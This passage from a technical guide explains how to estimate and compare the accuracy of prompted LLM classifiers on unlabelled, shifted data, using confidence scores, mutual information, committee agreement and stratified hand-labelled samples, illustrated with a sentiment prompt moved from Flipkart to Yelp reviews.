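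An analyst who knows how the data has shifted can do much better. If only the label mix has changed, she can estimate the new mix and use it to weight the source accuracy of each class. If only the inputs have changed, and the source contains examples of every kind of target review, she can give more weight to source reviews that resemble common target reviews. But evidence for either assumption has to come from outside the unlabelled data, such as knowledge of how Yelp collects its reviews.

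An estimate can be too optimistic when it accounts for only part of the shift. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates how well language models solve altered mathematics problems, using a standard statistical adjustment for observable differences. The estimate was too high when the changes were superficial, such as different numbers, and further off when the problems needed a different line of reasoning. The study also calculates a worst case for an assumed amount of hidden change. If that amount is large enough, the worst case falls to the true performance, but users have to decide how much to assume.

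### The main early test on language models

*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested such estimates on prompted models. The study used four base models from Meta with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and each prompt contained three to five labelled examples. The 91 datasets came from three collections: MMLU exam questions, other multiple-choice questions, and questions with free-form answers. Pairing each model with each collection gave 12 settings.

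Their own method replaces the average with a fuller description of the confidences, and learns from other datasets what that description implies:

1. Run the model on many labelled datasets and record its confidence in each answer.
2. For each dataset, sort the confidences and take 20 or 100 evenly spaced values from the sorted list.
3. Train a small program, which they call a meta-model, to predict a dataset's accuracy from these values.
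4. Give the meta-model the same values for a new, unlabelled dataset.

The best version of the meta-model beat all the simpler estimators in 8 of the 12 settings. On average, its estimates were as accurate as those from labelling 40 examples from each new dataset. The table shows the average error in percentage points for the eight multiple-choice settings. The meta-model column is for a version based on decision trees. The "same guess" column shows the error from assuming that accuracy on a new dataset will equal the average over the other datasets.

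| Model | Questions | Same guess | Average confidence | Average confidence, temperature-scaled | Average thresholded confidence | Meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | MMLU | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 5.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | Other | 10.3 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 34.7 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | MMLU | 9.9 | 5.1 | 14.1 | 20.5 | 5.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | Other | 11.4 | 8.6 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 11.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | MMLU | 3.5 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 24.5 | 3.8 |
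| OPT-6.7B | Other | 10.7 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 37.6 | 2.6 |
| OPT-13B | MMLU | 4.3 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 24.7 | 4.5 |
| OPT-13B | Other | 11.5 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 29.4 | 2.5 |

No method was reliable in every setting. Temperature scaling reduced the error of average confidence to 2.7 points in one setting but raised it to 14 in two others. Even the meta-model was off by 11.5 points for LLaMA-13B on the other multiple-choice questions, where plain average confidence did better.

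Some of the good results also mean less than they seem to. The two OPT models got only about 27% of the MMLU questions right, when random guessing among four options gives 25%. Their accuracy could hardly vary between subjects, so predicting the same accuracy for every subject gave the best estimate.

Average thresholded confidence, which did best in Garg and colleagues' tests, was by far the worst method here. One likely reason is that Fu and colleagues carried thresholds between different tasks, whereas Garg and colleagues kept the task and the labels the same. There is little reason to expect a threshold chosen on one task to balance high-confidence errors against low-confidence correct answers on another. Moving a sentiment prompt from Flipkart to Yelp keeps the task the same, so the threshold method might do better for the analyst than it did in this table. Fu and colleagues didn't test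 difference of confidences.

The meta-model would be difficult for her to use because it needs dozens of labelled datasets, preferably with at least 100 examples each, and she has only one. A company that has already run the same model on many labelled classification tasks could train one more easily. A large unlabelled batch would also help. In the setting with the lowest error, increasing the number of unlabelled questions from 200 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 3.9 to 2.6 points.

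These results are for base models from 2022 and 2023. Fu and colleagues left out instruction-trained models, partly because that training can damage calibration. Little is therefore known about how well the estimators work for the chat models people now use as classifiers.

A newer study, *Operadic consistency* (2026), measures how consistent a model's answers are on questions that take several steps to solve. For each dataset, the study fitted a straight line between consistency and accuracy for 11 models, then used it to predict the accuracy of a twelfth. The predictions were off by only about three points on average. But fitting the line requires the accuracy of the other 11 models on the same dataset, so someone must already have labelled it. The method would therefore help the analyst judge a new model on Flipkart, but not her existing model on Yelp.

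### Combining confidence with the spread of predictions

A failing classifier sometimes assigns most inputs to a few labels. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) found this in image classifiers tested on damaged photographs, and proposed measuring how evenly the predictions are spread over the labels, which it calls dispersity. Average confidence doesn't measure this, because a model can confidently give every input the same label.

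Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures of confidence, dispersity or both. The best one overall was the nuclear norm. To calculate it, write the label probabilities in a table P with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k labels. Then add up the table's singular values σᵢ, which measure how far the rows extend in independent directions, and rescale the sum so that it can't exceed 1:

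nuclear norm score = Σ σᵢ / √(n · min(n, k))

With two labels, the score behaves like this:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Half certainly positive, half certainly negative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% certainly positive, 10% certainly negative | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| All certainly positive | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Every review undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The score is high only if the model is confident and uses both labels. To estimate accuracy from it, you need to fit a line between score and accuracy across labelled datasets with different amounts of shift.

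Deng and colleagues used R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how well such a line fits. Averaged over their image tests, R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.891 for average thresholded confidence, 0.865 for difference of confidences and 0.863 for average confidence. The last two values are almost the same because, for a given model, the two measures differ only by a constant. The R² for average confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.98, depending on the network and the images.

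The nuclear norm works best when the true labels are evenly mixed. A batch in which 90% of the reviews really are positive would lower the score, even if the model labelled every review correctly. In tests with unequal classes, the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common one. In a 90/10 batch of reviews, the rarer class has only 11% as many reviews as the more common one.

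Average confidence and difference of confidences worked well in the same tests, despite the problem shown in the example of positive and negative reviews. This is probably because differences in confidence between ImageNet's 1,000 classes averaged out. When there are only two or three labels, a change in their mix can have a much larger effect.

These dispersity results are all for images. The closest work on text, *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), measures the spread of hidden states instead of the spread of predicted labels. The researchers grouped questions that LLaMA models had answered, including some from MMLU, into sets of 100, with accuracy ranging from 0% to 100%. Hidden states were further apart on average in sets with more right answers.

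They recommend this measure for ranking inputs by difficulty and don't present it as a calibrated estimate of accuracy. Each comparison also used questions from a single dataset. Yelp reviews cover more varied subjects than Flipkart reviews, including restaurants, dentists and garages, and that alone might make their hidden states further apart.

### A second model as a judge

If a model is confidently wrong, another model may disagree with it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use this idea for image classifiers. Their second judge is CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions. The method works in four steps:

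1. Have both models assign label probabilities to the unlabelled target images.
2. Choose a temperature for CLIP that brings its probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's, because the two models express confidence on different scales.
3. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, with more weight on the more confident model.
4. Score each image by how much the classifier's probabilities overlap with this average, then apply a threshold chosen on source data, as in average thresholded confidence.

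The new method's error averaged 6.5 percentage points over 18 sets of images, compared with 8.5 for average thresholded confidence, 12.3 for average confidence and 12.7 for difference of confidences. But it had the lowest error on only 6 of the 18 sets. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for average confidence.

It's also unclear how much CLIP, the second judge, contributed. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a model that gave random probabilities, the error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below that of average thresholded confidence. Treating CLIP's labels as the truth gave an error of 10.3 points. So much of the method's success seems to come from the threshold, and CLIP is more useful as a partial correction than as a substitute for human labels.

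They leave language for future work. An analyst could try a simple version by having a second LLM label the same Yelp reviews and counting how often the two models agree. But the agreement rate can differ from her model's accuracy. Suppose her model is right on 80% of the reviews and the second model on 90%, with two possible labels. If their errors are unrelated, the models agree on 74% of the reviews. If the second model is wrong only on reviews that the first also gets wrong, they agree on 90%. If they never get the same review wrong, they agree on 70%.

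Models with similar training are likely to share errors. Garg and colleagues tested a method that trains the same kind of network twice on the same data, with different random choices, and uses the two networks' rate of agreement as the accuracy estimate. The estimate was off by 17.9 points on the Amazon reviews and 16.7 on the online comments, far worse than the threshold method. Two LLMs from different companies may differ more than those networks did, but if neither can answer "neutral", both can give the same wrong label with high confidence.

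A second model can also predict errors directly. Rammouz and colleagues estimate accuracy as the share of inputs for which the second model predicts no error, and some of the models they use are LLMs. They judge the estimates by whether they rank datasets correctly by accuracy, so estimates that were 20 points too high for every dataset would get a perfect score. A correct ranking may be enough to decide which product category to check first, but the analyst needs to know how accurate her prompt is on Yelp, so she would have to compare the estimate with at least a small sample of hand-labelled reviews.

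## Using confidence to choose between prompts

Suppose the analyst's search on Flipkart produced ten prompts with about the same accuracy there, and she wants the one that will work best on Yelp. She has no labelled Yelp reviews, but she can run all ten on a few hundred unlabelled ones and compare the label probabilities. Choosing a prompt this way is in one respect easier than estimating its accuracy, because scores that are ten points too high for every prompt still rank the prompts correctly. The choice can matter a lot, since the Flipkart prompts in the 2023 tests by Li, Wang and colleagues varied so widely on Yelp.

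### How much accuracy depends on the prompt

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five versions of each prompt on ten instruction-trained models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. The position of the instruction had a large effect. One version put the instruction and the list of labels before the text and asked for the answer after it. The table compares that version's accuracy with the average accuracy of three versions that kept the instruction next to the question.

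| Model | Film reviews (SST-2), together | Film reviews, separated | News topics (AG News), together | News topics, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.842 | 0.620 | 0.747 | 0.276 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.921 | 0.860 | 0.818 | 0.474 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.923 | 0.488 | 0.787 | 0.338 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.884 | 0.434 | 0.739 | 0.416 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.897 | 0.832 | 0.892 | 0.660 |

On two sets of reasoning questions, the same change moved accuracy by at most 6 points. Larger models weren't reliably more stable. On film reviews, the gap between the best and worst of four versions was 8 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for Mistral-7B.

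Some of these failures are probably about format. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason, the gap on film reviews was 92 points, so the model was right at most 8% of the time with its worst prompt. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the model probably wrote something that didn't count as a label, rather than just confusing positive with negative. Label mass should reveal this kind of failure, so the analyst can drop any prompt with very low label mass before comparing the others.

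### Average confidence and the one-label prompt

The simplest rule is to keep the prompt with the highest average confidence, but this can select the less accurate prompt. Suppose half of the Yelp reviews are positive and half are negative. With prompt A, the model answers "positive" to every review with a confidence of 0.99, and it is right 50% of the time. With prompt B, it answers "positive" to half of the reviews and "negative" to the other half, always with a confidence of 0.88, and it is right 88% of the time.

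A confidence score may rank the answers from one prompt well and still be useless for comparing two prompts, because changing the prompt can raise or lower all the confidences together. Kim and Kang's scores, for example, rose sharply when only the text before the answers changed.

Comparing raw label probabilities, without scaling them to sum to one, can make this worse. For Mistral-7B with one version of the film-review prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee measured an ECE of 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with scaled ones. The model must therefore have been right at least 89% of the time while giving its chosen label an average raw probability of 0.11 or less. An analyst ranking prompts by raw probability would probably have discarded this prompt.

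### Mutual information

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, proposed a score that avoids the one-label failure. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) · log p(y)

With two labels, entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and 0.69 when each has half. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing a review reduces uncertainty about which label the model will give it. To estimate it for one prompt:

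1. Run the prompt on N unlabelled reviews and scale each review's label probabilities to sum to one.
2. Average these probabilities over all the reviews, and calculate the entropy of the average.
3. Calculate the entropy for each review separately, and average the results.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.

mutual information = H( (1/N) · Σ p(y | xᵢ) ) − (1/N) · Σ H( p(y | xᵢ) )

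The first term is high if the model uses all the labels about equally often, and the second is low if the model is confident about each review.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 88% |

Prompt A scores zero because its answer never depends on the review. Other label-free methods also need protection against constant answers. According to the survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), many methods for image models reward both confidence on each input and an even mix of labels overall. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that a model can predict from one another. It adds a consistency check because labels would also be easy to predict if every input had the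 same one.

Sorensen and colleagues tested mutual information on eight datasets, with 20 prompts and 500 inputs for each. With the largest version of GPT-3, the chosen prompt's accuracy was on average 90% of the way from the average prompt's accuracy to the best prompt's. For example, if the average prompt were right 70% of the time and the best 80%, the chosen prompt would be right 79% of the time. The chosen prompt was the best of the 20 on three of the eight datasets.

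Two unlabelled examples were enough for the method to choose a prompt well above the average. With so few examples, choosing by mutual information worked better than labelling the same examples and comparing accuracy. As the number of examples grew, comparing accuracy often became the better method.

A prompt chosen with one model also tended to work well with others. Sorensen and colleagues used each of eight models to choose prompts for all eight, and the average gain was negative in only one of the 64 combinations. An analyst whose provider hides log-probabilities could therefore try choosing her prompt with an open model. But all eight were older base models, which may have more in common with each other than an open model has with a current commercial one.

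### Dividing reviews by the wrong property

Mutual information measures how strongly the answers depend on the reviews, but the answers can depend on the wrong feature of a review. Suppose prompt C asks about the "tone" of a review, and the model labels polite reviews "positive" and rude ones "negative". On Flipkart, happy customers were polite and unhappy ones rude, so C was as accurate as the other prompts. On Yelp, half the reviews are polite, but politeness is unrelated to whether the customer was happy.

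If the model answers with a confidence of 0.98, prompt C has a mutual information of 0.60 on Yelp, almost twice that of prompt B, but its answers are right only half the time. The analyst's labels wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the wrong property happened to match the right one in the Flipkart data she labeled.

Swapping the labels also leaves mutual information unchanged. If a prompt uses "1" and "2" as labels, the model might mix up which number means "positive". If it then gets every answer backwards, the mutual information is the same as for a perfect prompt. A few labelled Flipkart reviews would expose this mistake.

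With real prompts, the mismatch between mutual information and accuracy is milder. Two of Sorensen and colleagues' prompts for film reviews differ only in the order of "positive" and "negative" and in an accidentally repeated word. The prompt with a mutual information of 0.175 was 94.4% accurate, while the one with 0.260 was 89.8% accurate.

Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li (2023), in *Zero-shot Approach to Overcome Perturbation Sensitivity of Prompts*, describe a check that could rule out prompt C. They replace a word such as "great" in a sentence with an opposite, such as "terrible", or a synonym, such as "excellent". With a good sentiment prompt, the label should change for the opposite and stay the same for the synonym. They score each prompt by how often this happens. Replacing "great" with "terrible" in "the soup was great" barely affects how polite the sentence is, so the label from prompt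 C would usually stay the same and the prompt would get a low score.

In their tests with BERT models, the prompts that ranked highest by this score clearly outperformed the original handwritten prompt. The check needs no labels, but the user has to know which words should change the answer. That is easy for sentiment but much harder for a rule like TREC's about companies. A prompt that responds only to a few obvious words could pass the check and still fail on sarcasm.

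### Agreement between prompts

Another approach is to treat the candidates as a committee and keep the prompt that agrees with it most often. Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022), in *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, do this as follows:

1. For each prompt, add up the gap between the two most probable labels over all inputs. Split the prompts into a high group and a low group by this total, and discard the low group.
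2. For each input, average the log-probability of each label over the remaining prompts. The label with the highest average becomes the input's provisional label.
3. Calculate how often each prompt's answers match the provisional labels. They call this share its pseudo-accuracy.
4. Keep the prompt with the highest pseudo-accuracy.

A majority vote among several prompts can be more accurate than any one of them. If three prompts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Prompts for the same model tend to share errors, so the real gain is usually smaller.

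Liao and colleagues tested the method on 11 tasks with T0, a model fine-tuned on many tasks written as prompts. The candidate prompts averaged 60.7% accuracy, and the chosen prompts averaged 63.5%. On one small dataset of sentence pairs, choosing prompts with this method raised accuracy from 70.1% to 80.4%.

The method becomes less useful when most of the candidate prompts are bad. When Liao and colleagues replaced half of the prompts with deliberately poor ones, the chosen prompt still scored 59.0%, against 54.9% for the average candidate. When 80% of the prompts were poor, the advantage shrank to half a percentage point.

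It can also select the worst prompt. Suppose three of five candidates always produce the label "positive", like prompt A, and the other two are like prompt B. A majority vote then labels every review "positive", so the three useless prompts have a pseudo-accuracy of 100%, while the two good ones have about 50%.

Step 1 can even cause this failure, because it measures confidence. The gap between the two labels is 0.98 for prompt A and 0.76 for prompt B, so the filter would discard B and keep A. In Liao and colleagues' tests, filtering raised average accuracy by 0.6 points, so such cases can't have been common. But the analyst could check how often each prompt uses each label before applying the filter.

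A stronger model can replace the committee. In tests on reasoning tasks, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K2P*, compared the answers of two small current models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Ministral-3-3B, with those of the larger Qwen3.5-9B. They built 24 sets of candidate prompts. In 23 of the sets, the prompt with the highest agreement with the larger model on all the test questions (510 to 1,000 per task) was also the most accurate. When they measured agreement on 80 separate questions, this was true in only 12 sets. With 80 questions, an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is enough to change the order of similar prompts.

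The stronger model doesn't have to be right every time. With two labels, if it is wrong on a share η of inputs, and its errors are unrelated to those of the prompt, then

agreement = η + (1 − 2η) · accuracy

If η is 0.10, prompts with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90 have agreement rates of 0.74 and 0.82, so the better prompt still ranks first. The order can reverse if the stronger model's errors are related to a prompt's errors. For example, if the stronger model also confuses politeness with satisfaction, it will agree with prompt C.

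Agreement has other uses when labels are missing. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains the model to answer every prompt with the label that more than half of the prompts choose. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) has an LLM judge compare the outputs of two prompts at a time, which works even if the provider returns no log-probabilities.

### Comparing the scores

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, tested these scores under the same conditions on ten base models and 13 datasets, with 100 prompts per dataset. The results below are in macro-F1 and are for OPT 2.7B, a small model from Meta.

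No existing score was best on every dataset. Choosing prompts by the entropy of their predicted labels worked best on average, reaching 87.8% of the F1 of the best prompt for each dataset. This score measures only how evenly a prompt's answers are spread across the labels, not how confident they are. Mutual information worked best on datasets with uneven label mixes. Choosing the least confident prompt, the one with the highest average entropy, did no better than the average prompt. Choosing the prompt whose full text, including the input, was most probable did no better either.

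A version of mutual information that could choose a different prompt for each input reached 95.0% of the best prompt's F1, but its results were unstable when Yang and colleagues changed the set of 50 prompts it could choose from.

They got a better and more stable result by first correcting for label preference. They divided each label's probability by its average over the whole batch, much as batch calibration does with scores. With prompt A, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 on every review, so the average is also 0.99. Dividing and rescaling gives each label 0.50, which removes the false confidence. With prompt B, the model uses both labels equally, so its confidence remains 0.88.

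With this correction, the prompt chosen by mutual information reached 96.9% of the F1 of the best corrected prompt. Average entropy, which is closely related to average confidence, also became one of the two best scores for choosing prompts. The correction helped when it was also applied to the answers, but made the results worse when it was used only to choose the prompt.

Yang and colleagues left out datasets where always giving the most common label would do well, so these results don't cover extreme label mixes. Suppose 90% of the Yelp reviews are positive. A prompt that labels every review correctly with a confidence of 0.98 has a mutual information of 0.26. Another prompt, with the same confidence, labels all the negative reviews correctly but also labels so many positive ones negative that half its answers are "negative". Its mutual information is higher, at 0.60, although its accuracy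 is only 60%.

Mutual information's bias toward an even split may be stronger with current chat models. Sorensen and colleagues expected mutual information to work partly because they thought GPT-3 was well calibrated, but instruction-trained models often aren't. If nearly all confidences are close to 1, as with Gemma 4 31B in the tests by Cook and Song, the average entropy is near zero for every prompt, and mutual information depends almost entirely on how evenly the model's answers are spread across the labels. Both tests of mutual information used base models, so it's unclear how well the score works with the models an analyst would use today.

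### Attention as a sign that a prompt will transfer

All these scores need target inputs. In *Concentrate Attention*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to recognise, without any target data, which prompts transfer well. They optimised prompts on one set of reviews and tested them on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 points, with a range of 2.6 to 18.6.

To explain the difference, they measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. They summed the attention that the prompt's own tokens received when the model predicted the label. Among the few prompts they compared, those that transferred well received more attention in the later layers, and the amount varied less between inputs.

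They then built a score with three parts, all calculated on labelled source data. The first is the probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The second is higher for prompts that receive more attention from the model, and the third is higher for prompts whose attention pattern is more stable. Their full method also trains a program to choose a prompt for each input. With RoBERTa and prompts made of ordinary words, the full method raised accuracy on new datasets by 2.2 points on average.

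Most of that gain came from other parts of the method. Using the score alone to filter the prompts raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points over 18 comparisons and lowered it in four of them. The full method also improved three 7-billion-parameter chat models by one to two points on multiple-choice questions. So attention may contain some information about transfer, but the evidence for using it to choose prompts is weak. Using attention also requires an open-weight model, whereas an analyst can calculate mutual information from log-probabilities alone.

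### The best prompt may still be too inaccurate

The best of ten prompts may still not be good enough to use. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best prompt for each dataset had an average F1 of only 0.68, so even a perfect selection method would often have chosen a poor classifier. On one three-label task in Liao and colleagues' tests, the chosen prompt was 40.5% accurate, which was better than the average candidate's 38.7% but not much better than guessing.

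An analyst also can't set a minimum mutual information that guarantees adequate accuracy on every task. One of Sorensen and colleagues' film-review prompts had a mutual information of 0.026 but an accuracy of 85.2%. A prompt for commonsense questions with five options had a mutual information of 0.376 but an accuracy of 33.6%.

Pseudo-accuracy is easier to misread because it looks more like an estimate of accuracy. The table shows four of the nine prompts that Liao and colleagues list for RTE, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

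| Wording of the question | Accuracy on a small labelled set | Pseudo-accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Based on the previous passage, is it true that…" | 90.9% | 95.0% | 86.3% |
| "Therefore, it must be true that…" | 90.9% | 94.6% | 82.3% |
| "Are we justified in saying that…" | 84.9% | 86.6% | 75.8% |
| "Does it follow that…" | 90.9% | 82.0% | 73.3% |

Pseudo-accuracy ranked these four prompts correctly, while the small labelled set gave the same result for the best and the worst. But for all nine prompts, pseudo-accuracy was 9 to 12 points higher than true accuracy, because it counts a wrong answer as right whenever the committee makes the same mistake.

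If two prompts are close, the analyst can choose between them by labelling only the reviews on which they disagree. When the prompts give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so those reviews don't affect which prompt is more accurate. Suppose the prompts disagree on 60 of 1,000 Yelp reviews, and she finds that the first is right on 40 of these and the second on 20. The first prompt is then two percentage points more accurate on the batch. Its accuracy could still be anywhere from 4% to 98%, because she hasn't labelled any of the 940 reviews on which the prompts agree.

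## Deciding whether to use the prompt

No score calculated from unlabelled Yelp reviews can prove that the prompt works on them, so the analyst has to label some by hand. Confidence can still help her choose which reviews to label and which to leave to people afterwards. She could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the accuracy she needs and what each kind of error costs.
2. Read about 30 Yelp reviews and check that her list of labels covers them.
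3. Compare the prompt's confidence on Flipkart and Yelp, separately for each predicted label.
4. Label a sample of Yelp reviews that includes confident answers.
5. Use the prompt on everything, refer part of the work to people, or rewrite the prompt.

### What an error costs

She should set the required accuracy before she sees any results, because afterwards she may be tempted to accept whatever accuracy the prompt achieves. Accuracy alone may not be enough. If the company answers every complaint, a customer whose complaint is labelled "positive" gets no reply, while the opposite error only wastes a few minutes. In that case she also needs to set a limit on the share of complaints that the prompt misses.

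Costs also determine when a person should read a review. If the reader is always right, reading is worthwhile when

probability of a wrong label > cost of reading / cost of a wrong label

If reading a review costs $1 and a wrong label costs $4, she should refer any group of reviews in which the model gets more than a quarter wrong.

### Comparing confidence on source and target

On Flipkart she can record confidence by true label, but on Yelp she knows only the predicted labels, so the comparison has to use those. Suppose she has added "neutral" to her prompt and gets these figures:

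| Predicted label | Share, Flipkart | Share, Yelp | Average confidence, Flipkart | Average confidence, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 62% | 55% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | 8% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Negative | 30% | 25% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The model's average confidence over all reviews has fallen from 0.91 to 0.86, but its confidence in "positive" and "negative" answers has hardly changed. Almost all of the drop comes from "neutral" answers, which the model now gives more often and with less confidence. She should read some of the "neutral" reviews first.

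Each pattern has an obvious explanation and at least one other that the scores can't rule out:

| Change from Flipkart to Yelp | Obvious explanation | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence for every label | Yelp reviews are harder to classify | They are longer or formatted differently, and accuracy is the same |
| One label more common or less certain | The mix of labels has changed | The model uses that label for reviews it can't place |
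| No change | The prompt works as well as before | A label has a new meaning, or the model makes confident errors |
| Flipkart scores have also changed since the first test | The model or the software around it has changed | The reviews may differ as well |

A large drop in log-probability is a good reason to label more reviews before using the prompt, but the lack of a drop doesn't justify skipping labelling.

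### Why she must label confident answers too

If she has time to label 100 reviews, choosing the 100 with the lowest confidence is a sensible way to find errors to correct, since most errors are probably there, but it can't show how accurate the prompt is overall. Suppose 20% of the Yelp reviews fall below a confidence threshold, and the model is right on 60% of those. Its overall accuracy is 84% if it is right on 90% of the other reviews, but only 60% if it is right on 60% of them. A sample taken entirely from below the threshold would look the same in both cases.

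Researchers call confident errors "unknown unknowns". *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs, which confidently labels light-furred dogs as cats. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) points out that methods for choosing uncertain examples can't find such errors. The analyst could have the same problem with neutral reviews if the prompt allows only "positive" and "negative".

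A small sample of confident answers may also miss a rare problem. If 2% of the confident answers are wrong for the same reason, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of these errors.

### A stratified sample

To take a stratified sample, she divides the reviews into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 80% of the Yelp reviews are above her threshold and 20% are below it. She labels 50 from each group and finds that the model is right on 45 of the reviews above the threshold and 30 of those below.

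It would be a mistake to add these up and report an accuracy of 75%, because half of her sample comes from a group that contains only a fifth of the reviews. Each group has to count according to its share W of all reviews:

accuracy = 0.8 × 45/50 + 0.2 × 30/50 = 0.84

standard error = √( Σ W² · p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.8² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 50 + 0.2² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 50 ) ≈ 0.037

Here p is the accuracy in a group's sample and n is the number of labels. An approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.77 to 0.91.

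The simpler alternative is to label 100 reviews chosen at random from the whole batch. Suppose the model is right on 79 of them. The Wilson interval is a good choice here because it works better than the plus-or-minus rule in small samples and never goes below 0 or above 1:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 0.79, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the interval is about 0.70 to 0.86. The difference between the two samples' estimates, 0.84 and 0.79, could easily arise by chance.

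Stratifying doesn't automatically make the estimate more precise. If the true accuracies are 90% above the threshold and 60% below it, the standard errors with 100 labels are:

| Labels above / below the threshold | Standard error |
|---|---|
| No strata (simple random sample) | 0.037 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.037 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.035 |
| 71 / 29 | 0.034 |

The 80/20 split is proportional allocation, which divides the labels in proportion to group size. The 71/29 split is Neyman allocation, which gives more labels to groups that are large or have accuracies near 50%. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate, but she would need to know the accuracies in advance to calculate the split.

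In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested stratified samples on image classifiers, including one that, like a prompted LLM, had no training on the task. They formed the strata from the model's own predictions. Stratifying reduced the number of labels needed about tenfold on one dataset and fivefold on another, but not on a third. The gains depend on how well confidence predicts which answers are right. Badly calibrated confidence scores make the weighted estimate less precise but don't bias it.

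They also tested a difference estimator, which adds a correction to average confidence:

accuracy = average confidence on all reviews + average of (r − c) on the labelled sample

As in the Brier score, r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence. Suppose average confidence is 0.92 on all the Yelp reviews, and a random sample of 100 has an average confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.79. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.12 in the sample, so the estimate is 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80. This method uses average confidence more safely than the label-free estimators do, because the labels correct for the model's overconfidence on the Yelp data itself. With stratified samples, it performed about as well as the simple weighted average.

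### Deploy, refer or rewrite

Suppose the analyst needs an accuracy of 80%. Her stratified estimate is 84%, but the interval extends down to 77%, so 100 labels are too few to show that the prompt meets her requirement. If the estimate stayed at 84%, about 300 labels with proportional allocation would raise the lower end to 80%. She should fix the size of the second sample in advance. If she checks the interval after every few labels and stops as soon as the lower end reaches 80%, she will accept bad prompts too often.

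The same 100 labels do answer a different question. The Wilson interval for the error rate is 4% to 21% above the threshold and 28% to 54% below it. At $1 per reading and $4 per error, people should read a group if its error rate is over 25%, so the analyst can already refer the reviews below the threshold and leave the others to the model. For 1,000 reviews, the expected costs are:

| Who labels the reviews | Wrong labels | Reading cost | Cost of errors | Total |
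|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels all | 160 | $0 | $640 | $640 |
| People read the 200 below the threshold | 80 | $200 | $320 | $520 |
| People read all | 0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Referral also raises the estimated accuracy to 92%, assuming the readers make no mistakes. The advantage of the 50/50 split is that it lets her measure the smaller group well enough to decide what to do with it, although the overall estimate is no more precise than one from a simple random sample.

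She should consider rewriting the prompt if many of the errors have the same cause, such as a missing label or a different convention for mixed reviews. Referral won't help much if the model gave those wrong labels high probability. To avoid overfitting, she should test the rewritten prompt on newly labelled reviews.

### Comparing two prompts on the same reviews

To find out whether the rewritten prompt is better, she should run both prompts on the same reviews. As when she chose between the original candidates, only the reviews where exactly one prompt is right affect the comparison. Let b be the number that only the new prompt gets right and c the number that only the old one gets right:

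difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

McNemar's test gives the probability of a split between b and c at least as uneven as the one observed, assuming that each review only one prompt gets right is equally likely to favour either prompt. Suppose the new prompt alone is right on 7 of 100 reviews and the old one alone on 3. The new prompt is four percentage points more accurate in this sample, but ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3 about 34% of the time. With a split of 40 to 20, the probability would be about 1%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such comparisons, uses this exact calculation for fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation otherwise.

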